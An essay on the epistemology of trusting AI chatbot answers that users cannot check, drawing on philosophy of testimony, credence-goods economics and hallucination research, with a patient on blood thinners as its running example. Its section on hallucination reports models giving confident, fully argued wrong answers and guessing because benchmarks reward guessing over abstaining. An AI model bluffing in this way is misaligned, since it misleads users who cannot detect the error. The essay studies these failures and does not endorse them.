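# Relying on AI answers you cannot check

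## What makes an answer impossible for a user to check

People often ask AI chatbots about drug interactions, tenancy law, tax or boiler noises because they do not know the answer, so they also cannot tell whether the reply is right. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper on how laypeople should choose between rival experts, traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Chatbots have made the problem an everyday one and changed it slightly. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, a web search gives users documents to compare, while a chatbot often presents a finished synthesis before it shows any source.

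A patient with no medical training who takes a blood thinner, a drug that makes blood clot less readily, might ask a chatbot whether a supplement is safe to take with it. If the drug's effect is too weak, the patient risks clots, and if it is too strong, bleeding. The chatbot replies in four tidy paragraphs that the combination is generally fine at normal doses, and that the patient should watch for bruising and mention it at the next appointment. All of this may be correct, but the patient cannot tell from the answer or from what they already know.

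If the patient swallows the capsule because the chatbot said yes, the patient is deferring to the chatbot. *Deference* means believing or acting on an answer because of its source, not because one has judged the reasons for it. The alternative is *independent evaluation*, judging an answer by knowledge or tests that do not come from the source that gave it. Ringing a pharmacist counts, even though the patient then defers to the pharmacist, because the pharmacist's knowledge does not come from the chatbot, but asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not count. An *unverifiable answer* is one that the user cannot evaluate independently with the time and means available, even if someone else could.

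So the same four paragraphs can be checkable on a weekday afternoon, when the reader can phone someone, and uncheckable late on a Sunday night in a foreign town. Whether an answer can be checked also depends on who is reading it. Erkan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling*, put forty patients' questions about warfarin, a common blood thinner, to two chatbots of the time. Four cardiovascular surgeons graded the answers out of 5 without knowing which model had produced which. The surgeons could check the answers and found them mostly good. ChatGPT scored higher on scientific adequacy (4.38 against 4.17) and Gemini on clarity (4.69 against 4.48). A patient can judge only clarity, and one who agreed with the surgeons about it and chose on that basis would have picked the slightly less adequate set. The gaps are small, but a patient can't tell from high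 average grades which answer is the exception. Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, still called the reliability of chatbots on this class of drugs uncertain.

### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Goldman distinguishes between *esoteric* and *exoteric* statements. An esoteric statement belongs to a field of expertise, and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and a novice may be able to tell. A footnote divides esoteric statements into those a novice cannot assess because the words are unfamiliar and those a novice understands but still cannot assess. "This supplement is safe with your medication" is of the second kind. It is more likely to mislead than a sentence full of enzyme names, because understanding a sentence feels much like being able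 to judge it.

Goldman argued that whether a statement is esoteric depends on the position of the person considering it. His example was a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be one, but anyone standing in a Santa Fe street on the day will know.

NASA's *Five Millennium Catalog of Solar Eclipses* lists solar eclipses on 8 February, 4 August and 30 December 2130, but none in April, the month in Goldman's example. Goldman presumably picked the date for illustration, and the argument still holds, because people in Santa Fe will be able to see that there is no eclipse. But a reader with a table of eclipses can check the statement now, which makes it exoteric for that reader while it remains esoteric for readers without one. Whether someone can check a statement therefore depends on their means as much as on the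 date. Goldman's novices stay novices because of limits such as "time, cost, ability", at least until they have to make up their minds, and the patient with the capsule is under the same limits.

### Four kinds of answer

Users can recognise some answers as right on sight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the technology, includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One model answered "a sugar cube" and defended this line by line, saying that the cube looks dark once it is in the coffee and that people keep it on a high shelf. Another model, which worked through the clues before answering, said a coffee bean. Anyone can see that the coffee bean fits better. But the wrong answer also came with a full justification, and on an unfamiliar subject a reader might have accepted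 it.

Users can check other answers by following a procedure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A user who counts the letters will find one. Users can also check a citation by looking it up, although people skip this step. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a United States federal court sanctioned attorneys who had cited nonexistent court decisions generated by AI.

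Users can check other answers only by waiting to see what happens, such as "It will stay dry on Saturday" or "the rash will clear within a week." Checking takes no effort, but it comes after the decision. The delay matters little when the stakes are low, as with a picnic.

Finally, this user cannot check some answers at all, either before or after acting on them. If the patient takes the supplement for three months and nothing happens, the answer may have been right, or it may have been wrong and the patient lucky. If the patient does bleed, the blood thinner alone could have caused it. One person's history is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. A clinic that can measure how quickly the patient's blood clots can at least partly test the same answer.

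Economists sort goods in a similar way. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished ordinary goods, search goods and experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives petrol as an ordinary good, because its characteristics are well known, clothes as search goods, because the buyer inspects them before paying, and wine as an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that if the car runs again, the owner knows the problem is gone but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it.

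Their advice to the car owner is to ask for the replaced part. The old part shows that the mechanic did replace something, but only an owner able to inspect it can tell whether it needed replacing. The economists also recognize that the problem depends on the person, since a patient with a medical education may have no credence-goods problem with a doctor. They cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Other differences between doctors' households and everyone else's might explain some of that gap, but it is what one would expect if people who can judge the advice get different advice.

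The parallel does not extend to motive. The mechanic in these models knows what the car needs and may profit from concealing it, so the remedies (liability, or separating the doctor who prescribes from the pharmacist who sells) work by changing incentives. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expressly leave out experts who differ in their ability to diagnose. With a chatbot, the main worry is the kind of error they leave out, because the answer can be wrong even when nobody is hiding the right one.

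### How a language model produces an answer, and how it goes wrong

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (weights) to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based partly on human preferences and partly on whether a mathematical result or a piece of code is correct. Finally, they add components such as a chat window, filters and web access. The model generates a reply one fragment at a time, each based on the question and the text so far. Many models first write out intermediate steps. Unless the system also runs a search, the reply comes from the weights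 and has no source document behind it that the user could open.

Kalai and colleagues use *hallucination* to mean a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Part of their explanation is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not learned, and a made-up date has exactly the form of a true one. They prove a bound that links producing answers to judging them. Imagine a test made half of valid statements and half of randomly chosen plausible errors, and let the model act as judge by counting as valid whatever it assigns a probability above a fixed threshold. Then

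err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_judge is its error rate on the test, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the real frequencies at that threshold. With 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, and δ usually small after pre-training, the last two terms nearly vanish. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones. A related result gives a rule of thumb: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, expect the model, before post-training, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

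The rest of the explanation concerns grading. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know." Guessing can then only help. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, so an answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1−p), which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. (Their paper gives the penalty at that threshold as 2, which does not match its own formula.)

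Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. It adds that human raters also contribute to the problem by preferring answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". They are right, but such a system would be of little use to a patient.

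A user cannot work out from a published hallucination rate how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, divides the number of wrong answers a model gives by the number of questions it fails to answer correctly, including those it leaves unanswered. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on that measure, 4%. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other ten would have a rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its answers would be false. If another model got 40 right and 6 wrong and left 54 unanswered, its rate would be only 10%, but 6 of its 46 answers, about 13%, would be false. Developers' own figures can also change. Fortune (2026) found that the hallucination rate OpenAI gave for its model Astra went from 4.2% to 2% within hours on launch day.

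Whether the errors are visible matters more to the patient than the average. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a question left out something essential, only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or noted the gap before answering. In *AI and the problem of plausible answers*, the attorney Neal Fialkow (2026) describes the same problem from the user's side. An answer may reason soundly from a wrong starting point, and the user does not know which missing detail would invalidate it. In the supplement case, that detail might be the dose, or a third medicine the patient never thought to mention.

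A *plausible error* is a wrong answer that looks right to the user reading it. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported verifying answers only when they "seem wrong or unclear to me." That habit catches obvious errors but misses plausible ones.

### Neighbouring problems

An unverifiable answer may be true, unlike misinformation, which is false or misleading content in circulation, regardless of who believes it. The user has the same difficulty checking the answer whether it is true or false.

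Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including evidence in plain view. A pilot who trusts a faulty readout when the view out the window contradicts it could have checked but didn't. A patient who gets an AI answer they cannot check has no such evidence to look at. Both problems can lead to the same mistake, but telling people to pay closer attention helps only with automation bias.

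Opacity describes how an answer was produced. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) takes the term "epistemic opacity" from the philosopher Paul Humphreys and applies it to processes whose steps the person deciding cannot survey in time. An opaque process can still produce an answer that is easy to check, as with the letter count. A model can also set out every step of its reasoning about the supplement without making the patient any better able to judge the answer.

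When a model declines to answer, out of caution or for lack of knowledge, researchers call this refusal or abstention. Here, "refusing" and "declining to rely" always mean that a user has an answer and chooses not to believe it or act on it.

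## Why depending on others for knowledge can be reasonable

The patient who rings a pharmacist about the supplement no longer relies on the chatbot but still relies on someone else. The pharmacist may explain the interaction, and the patient may understand some of the explanation, but believes the conclusion mainly because a pharmacist said it. Philosophers call this *epistemic dependence*, having to rely on others for the evidence behind one's beliefs. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a rational person often has no better option than to rely on others in this way, and later writers on expertise still debate his argument.

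### Hardwig's argument

John Hardwig listed some things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine how to get the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to get it for all of them.

His argument covers claims for which there is evidence, meaning anything that counts towards establishing that a claim is true. In what follows, p is the claim, A is the expert and B is the layperson.

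1. B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p.
2. B may have made no inquiry into p, may lack the ability to make one, and may be unable to assess A's evidence or even to understand it.
3. B's belief in p can be rational all the same. Otherwise a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational.
4. A is better placed than B to judge p, so it is sometimes rational for B to refuse to think for oneself.

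In the first premise, B has reason to think that A did the work needed to find out. The work can be trivial, as when a petrol station attendant checks the oil, but an expert is someone whose inquiry has been long and systematic. Hardwig claimed only that experts are less likely to be mistaken than other people, and likely to be less badly mistaken. He did not define experts as people who are right, because then even an expert often couldn't say who the experts were.

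He used himself as an example for the second premise. He had struggled with first-year calculus and suspected that he could never have the evidence for relativity, however long he studied. He could read research on how the media affect voters, but he could not judge its methods. He also quoted Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who wrote that a layperson in an observatory would probably damage the instruments before observing anything, and could rightly assume a mistake in any observation that contradicted astronomy.

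Hardwig supports the third premise by arguing that denying it has an absurd consequence. If B's belief is irrational, then people become less rational as their culture learns more, because more of what bears on their beliefs lies beyond any one person's knowledge. This shows that deferring is not irrational in itself, but not that any particular act of deferring is rational. Someone who believes a pharmacist and someone who believes an astrologer both depend on another person, and only the first premise distinguishes the two cases.

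The fourth premise is the provocative one, because only someone with A's training can judge B's objections. B may therefore have to accept that an objection is bad while it still seems good. Hardwig added in a footnote that a patient who gets conflicting medical opinions should not diagnose the problem, "nor even read up" on it and then diagnose it. He did allow B to refuse to defer to A when A has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to A's peers, who can test the argument whatever A's motives are.

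Hardwig also conceded that if B has no way of finding out who the experts are, B has nobody to defer to, and rational deference "becomes impossible". He thought this happened only sometimes. Usually B can find somebody better informed, who can point to somebody better still, and even a lesser expert's opinion is better than B's own. But he admitted that a layperson can catch only the more obvious quacks, and would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about a doctor. B can ask another doctor, C, about A, but then B relies on C's judgement and still has to recognise C as someone worth asking. Hardwig therefore makes a strong case for deferring to an expert once B has found one, but offers little help with finding one.

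### Whether an expert's word is evidence

Hardwig held that B's reasons for trusting A, though good, are evidence only that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for p. He argued that the case for p is no stronger after B hears of A's evidence. If another expert has evidence against p, only A's own evidence can outweigh it, not B's confidence in A.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, named this the no-evidence thesis and rejected it: B's good reason to think that A has good reason to believe p is itself evidence for p. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence* (2015), supported the same conclusion with a theorem about probability. On a standard definition, X is evidence for Y if learning X should raise one's confidence in Y:

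Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y)

An expert's assertion that p is evidence for p when three conditions hold. The first two are that the assertion makes it more likely that the expert has strong evidence for p, and that the expert's having such evidence makes p more likely. These are not enough, because one fact can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. Moretti therefore adds that the assertion must not make p less likely for someone who already knows whether the expert has strong evidence. Moretti leaves out the social sciences, because a leading economist who announces that share prices will fall may cause the fall.

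Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient thinks the supplement is 50% likely to be safe and that there is a 30% chance the pharmacist has strong evidence that it is. The patient would put the chance of safety at 95% if the pharmacist has that evidence, and at about 31% if not. After the pharmacist says the supplement is safe, the patient becomes 90% sure that the pharmacist has the evidence. If the pharmacist's statement matters only as a sign of that evidence, the patient's confidence that the supplement is safe should rise to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.31, or about 89%.

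No new trial of the supplement has taken place, so Hardwig was right that the world's stock of evidence has not grown. But the patient has learned something that bears on whether to take the capsule. Moretti suggests that Hardwig could use this distinction to say only that testimony is not evidence for a community as a whole. Moretti thinks this would gain Hardwig little, because people who call an expert's testimony evidence, in court for example, hardly ever mean evidence for a whole community. Worsnip's survey of the debate, *Deference to Experts*, reports that recent work has moved away from Hardwig's claim.

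Hardwig can give up that claim and keep most of his argument. He wrote that most of it needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. And if an expert's word is evidence, its strength depends on how likely it is that the expert has done the work.

### Where the chain of experts ends

Hardwig also held that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. His best example, a particle physics paper with 99 authors, does not fit this well. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then went through millions of pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. William Bugg, one of the physicists, explained the process to Hardwig, who concluded that many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article.

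Hardwig offered two ways to describe who knows a result that a team of physicists produced. Individual physicists may know it "vicariously", without having all the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. Or the team may know it even though no single member does. He left the choice to the reader, but on either description no one person has all the evidence.

Moretti, following Almassi, points out that the no-evidence thesis makes the difficulty worse, because scientists take most of their premises from other scientists. If a colleague's word is no evidence, then A often has no evidence for p either, and B is wrong to think that A does. A lecturer who teaches introductory physics has not repeated the experiments behind the syllabus, but has plenty of evidence for what it says if testimony counts as evidence.

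The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a case devised by Jennifer Lackey. A creationist teacher has read the textbooks on evolution and does not believe them, but tells her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the children can come to know this from her, although she does not know it herself. If that is right, the people in the middle of a chain do not have to know or even believe what they pass on. They must still report the result faithfully, and the evidence must exist somewhere, though possibly in pieces that different people hold. This is more realistic than requiring Hardwig's single knower, but B will find it harder to check, because B usually meets only the last person in the chain.

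Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, thinks that scientists in large collaborations can gain knowledge through trust, even though they often lack good grounds for thinking that every colleague did the job properly. If a scientist knew that a colleague knew something, she could infer that it was true, since nobody can know something false, and she wouldn't need trust. Kappel treats trust as a disposition to believe a source without first reasoning about its reliability. On his account, the disposition has to discriminate between sources and stop when there are signs that something is wrong.

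### Thinking for oneself

Hardwig presented his conclusion as a break with Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant gives three maxims of common human understanding: to think for oneself, to think from everyone else's standpoint, and to think consistently. He calls the tendency to let one's reason be passive "prejudice".

Hardwig took the first maxim to express a view he also found in Descartes, that a rational and responsible person relies only on their own judgement. He called this a "romantic ideal". A talented person might stop depending on any one expert by learning the subject, but anyone who tried to stop depending on all experts would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested", and so less rational than the ones they gave up.

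This is a convincing criticism of complete self-reliance, but it is much less clear whether Kant recommended that. In *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2016) describes the ideal of taking nobody's word for anything and finding everything out alone, and has trouble naming any philosopher who held it. Frederick Schmitt reads Kant as hostile to testimony. But according to Ahlstrom-Vij, Joseph Shieber argues in *Between Autonomy and Authority* (2010) that the maxim applies only to philosophy, morality and mathematics. On Shieber's reading, Kant lets people believe what others tell them about empirical matters unless they have reason to doubt it.

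Cohen's reading of Kant in *Kant on Epistemic Autonomy* makes the maxim more useful to a layperson. A prejudice, for Kant, is a bad rule for forming beliefs, such as believing what one wishes were true, what one has always believed, or what one's parents believe. Cohen lists testimony beside evidence and proof as a ground for belief that can be good enough. A patient who believes the pharmacist because pharmacists study drug interactions is therefore not prejudiced in Kant's sense, but a patient who believes the pharmacist only because the family always has may be. Cohen also imagines a scientist who implants a good rule of thinking in someone's brain. That person would follow the rule without knowing what makes it good, and on Cohen's reading, Kant would not call this autonomy.

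On this reading, Kant and Hardwig hold similar views. Both want the patient to have a reason for trusting the pharmacist, and neither tells the patient to study pharmacology. Hardwig overstates his own view when he writes that rationality can consist in "passively and uncritically accepting" what experts say. His first premise requires a layperson to have good reasons for relying on an expert. The layperson can accept the expert's judgment of a claim while still judging the expert, and can refuse one who is biased or dishonest.

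Worsnip gives a further reason for people without expertise to stop judging a claim themselves. Laypeople who work through raw climate data without the training to understand it make a mistake in procedure, even if they reach the right answer. Below some level of competence, adding their own assessment is only likely to make things worse. But an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads has no special authority on how to weigh the risk of infection against the harm of isolation. A pharmacist can tell a patient how likely bleeding is if they take a supplement, but the patient has to decide whether the supplement is worth that risk.

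### Two theories of testimony

Philosophers who study *testimony*, which is anything a person is told and might believe on the teller's word, mostly agree that it is an important source of knowledge. They disagree about how much reason a person needs for trusting the teller. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that even David Hume, who is associated with the theory that demands more reason, thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as testimony is a separate dispute.

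*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) introduces the disagreement with the example of a stranger who says she grew up in Spokane, where the weather is nothing like Seattle's. The listener has no particular reason to trust or distrust her. Hume's followers would say that the listener should suspend judgement, while followers of his contemporary Thomas Reid would say that the listener may believe her.

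Hume's side is called *reductionism* because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. On this view, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on other people's testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated *defeater*, a reason to think that what the speaker said is false or unlikely to be true.

Global reductionists ask for evidence that people in general tend to tell the truth, but few people could ever collect it. Checking Alice's reports often means asking Bill, and checking Bill's means asking somebody else. Reliability also varies by subject, since people are much better at reporting their own taste in music than at reporting on politics. Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. If a friend has announced new puppies before, and a visit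 confirmed it, it is reasonable to believe the friend's next announcement.

Critics reply that small children believe their parents without any such record, and that a traveller can reasonably follow a stranger's directions to a hotel. They also cite research that found people detect lies only slightly more often than chance. Timothy Levine and colleagues, whom Ahlstrom-Vij quotes, called this one of the best-documented findings in their field. Reductionists answer that the situation gives the hearer reasons to believe the speaker, even when the hearer knows little about them.

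Goldman suggests how children might get evidence for trusting what people say. A child hears adults talk about the cat or the toy under the piano, and can see both the object and the adult looking at it. The child could infer that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman does not insist on this idea, and it would be of limited help to a novice, because the child's evidence comes from statements the child can check. That evidence gives much weaker support to trusting people about drug interactions, where the patient has never been able to check what anyone says.

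Reid's side is called *anti-reductionism* or non-reductionism. It holds that being told something is already a reason to believe it, though other reasons can override it. Reid compared testimony with perception. People trust their eyes without first proving that eyes are reliable, and he thought nature or God had also disposed them to tell the truth, to believe what they are told, and to have some sense of when not to believe it.

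Under Tyler Burge's *Acceptance Principle* (1993), a hearer who understands a claim presented as true is entitled to accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thought this followed from the nature of reason and needed no support from experience. He argued that an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and that rational beings have capacities, such as perception and memory, that generally lead them to true beliefs. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth.

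Lying poses a difficulty because it can be rational to lie. Burge answered that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of personal interest. A liar acts against that function, and a hearer may presume that a speaker is not lying unless there are special grounds for suspicion.

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts Burge's proof of it, because something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's danger detector, for example, may go off mostly when there is no danger and still keep the rabbit alive. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth, it does not follow that what people say is usually true. Much testimony also depends on what speakers have seen, and Burge later gave up the view that perception is reliable by its nature. If Graham is right, the principle depends on how people actually behave.

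Richard Foley (1994) defended a similar position with a different argument. He held that people have "fundamental authority" for one another, so it is reasonable to be influenced by someone's opinion without special information about that person's reliability. He contrasted this with derivative authority, which comes from knowing that the speaker is well placed to be right. Goldman notes that Foley also based fundamental authority on trust in oneself and on other people's similarity to oneself, and asks whether authority that needs such support is really fundamental.

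### The charge of blind trust

Goldman's main complaint is that Burge and Foley seem to license "blind" trust. He imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions. Then the driver looks and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and not facing the road. That observation removes the driver's reason to believe the descriptions.

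Anti-reductionists can reply that the driver was entitled to believe at first and that the blindfold is a defeater, and Goldman grants that this reply may be open to them. Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also require a hearer to watch for defeaters. This requirement helps answer the charge of gullibility, which critics press with the example of an anonymous blogger whom a reader has no reason either to doubt or to trust.

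The reply works well in Goldman's example because anybody can see a blindfold and knows what it means. A novice usually has less evidence for judging an expert. A patient may notice that the pharmacist is distracted or is keen to sell the supplement. But a patient who doesn't know that the dose matters will not notice that the pharmacist forgot to ask about it. People go to experts because they lack knowledge, and they often need that same knowledge to notice when the expert has made a mistake.

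Ahlstrom-Vij defends even blind trust, if the sources are good. His example is Ted, who believes whatever he reads from certain online sources and knows nothing about their credentials. If the sources are reliable, and would still have been reliable had things gone slightly differently, Ted gets true beliefs. Investigating the sources would only lead him to keep trusting them or, if he did it badly, might lead him to switch to worse ones.

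This is good advice for people who run schools, and Ahlstrom-Vij's own examples include teachers and textbooks. Improving what pupils read is often easier than teaching every pupil to detect errors. Ted can do much less with the advice, because the argument assumes that his sources are reliable, and a reader with the same habits but bad sources would feel exactly as he does.

Local reductionism is hard to satisfy when the hearer knows nothing about the subject. The patient needs grounds for trusting this pharmacist on this sort of question, and past advice cannot provide them because the patient was never able to check it. A friend's recommendation and the certificate on the wall are more testimony. The patient is left with observations, such as how carefully the pharmacist asks questions, and general experience of how people behave when they could lose their jobs over mistakes.

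Anti-reductionism sets a low standard for accepting testimony. The patient has to understand the statement and have no stronger reason to reject it. On more demanding versions, the patient must also stay alert for such reasons. But Burge's principle does not cover every expert statement, because it applies only to statements the hearer understands. Hardwig imagines hearing from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, without knowing what a quark is. He takes seriously the idea that he might know this vicariously, but he could not use Burge's principle to justify accepting it.

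Lackey's own theory lies between the two. The hearer needs some reasons that do not come from testimony, enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. This seems closest to what happens at a pharmacy counter. The patient can meet the first condition, but the second depends on the pharmacist, whose reliability the patient may be unable to confirm.

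When two pharmacists disagree, a patient cannot believe both, so a default right to believe what one is told does not help. Goldman therefore leaves the general theory of testimony unsettled and turns to five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between experts. If the patient cannot rank the pharmacists, Hardwig advises suspending belief or, where that is impossible or undesirable, admitting that the choice has no rational basis. Worsnip reports that Michael Huemer also recommends suspending judgement when experts are widely divided, on the grounds that if trained people with the evidence cannot settle a question, a layperson is even less likely to do so alone.

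## Whether an AI system can be an authority, and how much weight it deserves

The two pharmacists mean what they say and could lose their licences over bad advice. If the patient asks a chatbot instead, it is not obvious that anyone has told the patient anything. The answer might be testimony, or it might be more like a thermometer reading, and the difference affects how much support the patient needs before believing it. Burge thought people may accept an intelligible statement by default because it is a sign that a rational being produced it. That reason does not apply to a thermometer found in a drawer, which people should trust only if they have grounds for thinking it works.

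### Testimony, instrument reading or neither

The orthodox view is that people can learn from chatbots only as they learn from instruments such as thermometers. Faria (2024) summarizes the argument for it in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*: to testify that something is true, a speaker must believe it, intend to testify to it, and be a responsible agent, and chatbots do not meet these conditions.

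The condition about belief is the easiest to doubt. If Lackey's creationist teacher can testify about evolution without believing in it, then lack of belief alone does not disqualify a chatbot.

Intention is a harder problem for counting chatbot answers as testimony. On Lackey's definition, quoted in Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), a speaker testifies by an act of communication if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, or if it is reasonable to take it as conveying that information. Chatbots seem to meet the second condition, because the patient reasonably takes "generally fine at normal doses" to convey information. But Lackey reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. Elizabeth Fricker likewise calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", though she thinks a passenger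 who learns that the voice is automated has no less reason to believe the train time.

Freiman replies that people can testify without intending to. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady counts a private diary as testimony, and Lackey gives the example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death. These cases show that testimony does not need an intended audience, but they leave open whether it needs an author with a mind, since Plath presumably meant what she wrote.

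The remaining condition, responsibility, has a long history. Freiman recounts Steven Shapin's study of seventeenth-century England, where men of science relied on the word of gentlemen because gentlemen were supposedly free of the money worries that might tempt a merchant to lie. Modern philosophers no longer tie this condition to social class, but they still hold that a speaker must answer for what they say. Goldberg points out that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, never the computer. Annette Baier similarly distinguished trust, which a friend can betray, from reliance, which a climber's rope can only disappoint by snapping.

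Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. That seems too strict. A commuter whose timetable app has been right every morning for a year has good reason to believe it, even if nobody vouches for it, because the commuter has seen the trains come. But a patient who asks a chatbot about a supplement and never finds out whether the answer was right has no such track record to rely on, so someone would have to take responsibility for the advice to make up for that.

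Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, adds that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listener, and calls this care a kind of respect. The chatbot's suggestion that the patient mention the supplement at the next appointment reads like such care, whether or not anyone felt it.

Freiman thinks that neither category fits. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) he rejected the comparison with instruments, which give signs and indications where a chatbot produces sentences, and he rejected ordinary testimony because the concept assumes a human speaker. He now proposes a separate concept, *AI-testimony*. A person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if four things hold:

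- The output states a claim, or the person can infer the claim from it.
- An AI system generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
- Receiving it feels much like hearing the same thing from a person.
- The claim is true.

A defibrillator that gives a bystander instructions for attaching the pads fails the second condition because somebody wrote them in advance. A phone that reads out a text message from your brother also fails, because the message is your brother's testimony. Freiman's example of a system that passes is Helen, a virtual assistant that looked up the number of Covid vaccine doses worldwide and put the figure into a sentence. No human had thought of that sentence or decided to send it. He expects the output of language models to qualify too.

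The concept describes how people use chatbots better than either older category does, but it offers too little guidance on when to believe them. The definition doesn't require the system to be reliable. If one of DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday had been right by luck, it would have met all four conditions, and a user who believed it would count as knowing the date. The condition about how the answer feels could even make this problem worse, because developers can make a bad answer feel human as easily as a good one. Freiman himself mentions chatbots whose words appear slowly, as if someone were typing them.

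Freiman also moves responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system. So many of them contribute to each answer that it is hard to say who is to blame for a false one, and he leaves that problem for later work.

Some older objections to machine testimony have become weaker. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) used the term "quasi-testimony" for what devices produce and listed four differences between humans and instruments. Freiman recalls that the two thought machines could not understand puns or deal skilfully with a question asked out of context. Chatbots now do both, but they are no more accountable than earlier machines, so the objection based on responsibility has held up better than the one based on ability.

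Other philosophers prefer to leave open what chatbots are. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) proposes classifying the beliefs people get from chatbots without starting from the AI's properties. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* compares a policy of revising concepts such as testimony with one of modelling AI systems as testifiers.

The comparison with a thermometer is still useful to the patient, mainly for showing how a chatbot differs. A thermometer measures one quantity and anyone can test it against a better one, but a chatbot answers questions about anything, and may be good on tenancy law and poor on blood thinners. Evidence that it works therefore has to come from questions like the patient's.

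### Responsibility for systems that nobody fully understands

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that having no one to hold responsible is already a problem for scientists. She starts from Hardwig's work on research teams. Scientists who cannot check a colleague's results have to trust the colleague not to be fraudulent or careless, as well as rely on the results. Such trust makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility. It need not be blind, because scientists document their work so that others can examine it later, and reviewers look for mistakes, although everybody then has to trust the reviewers.

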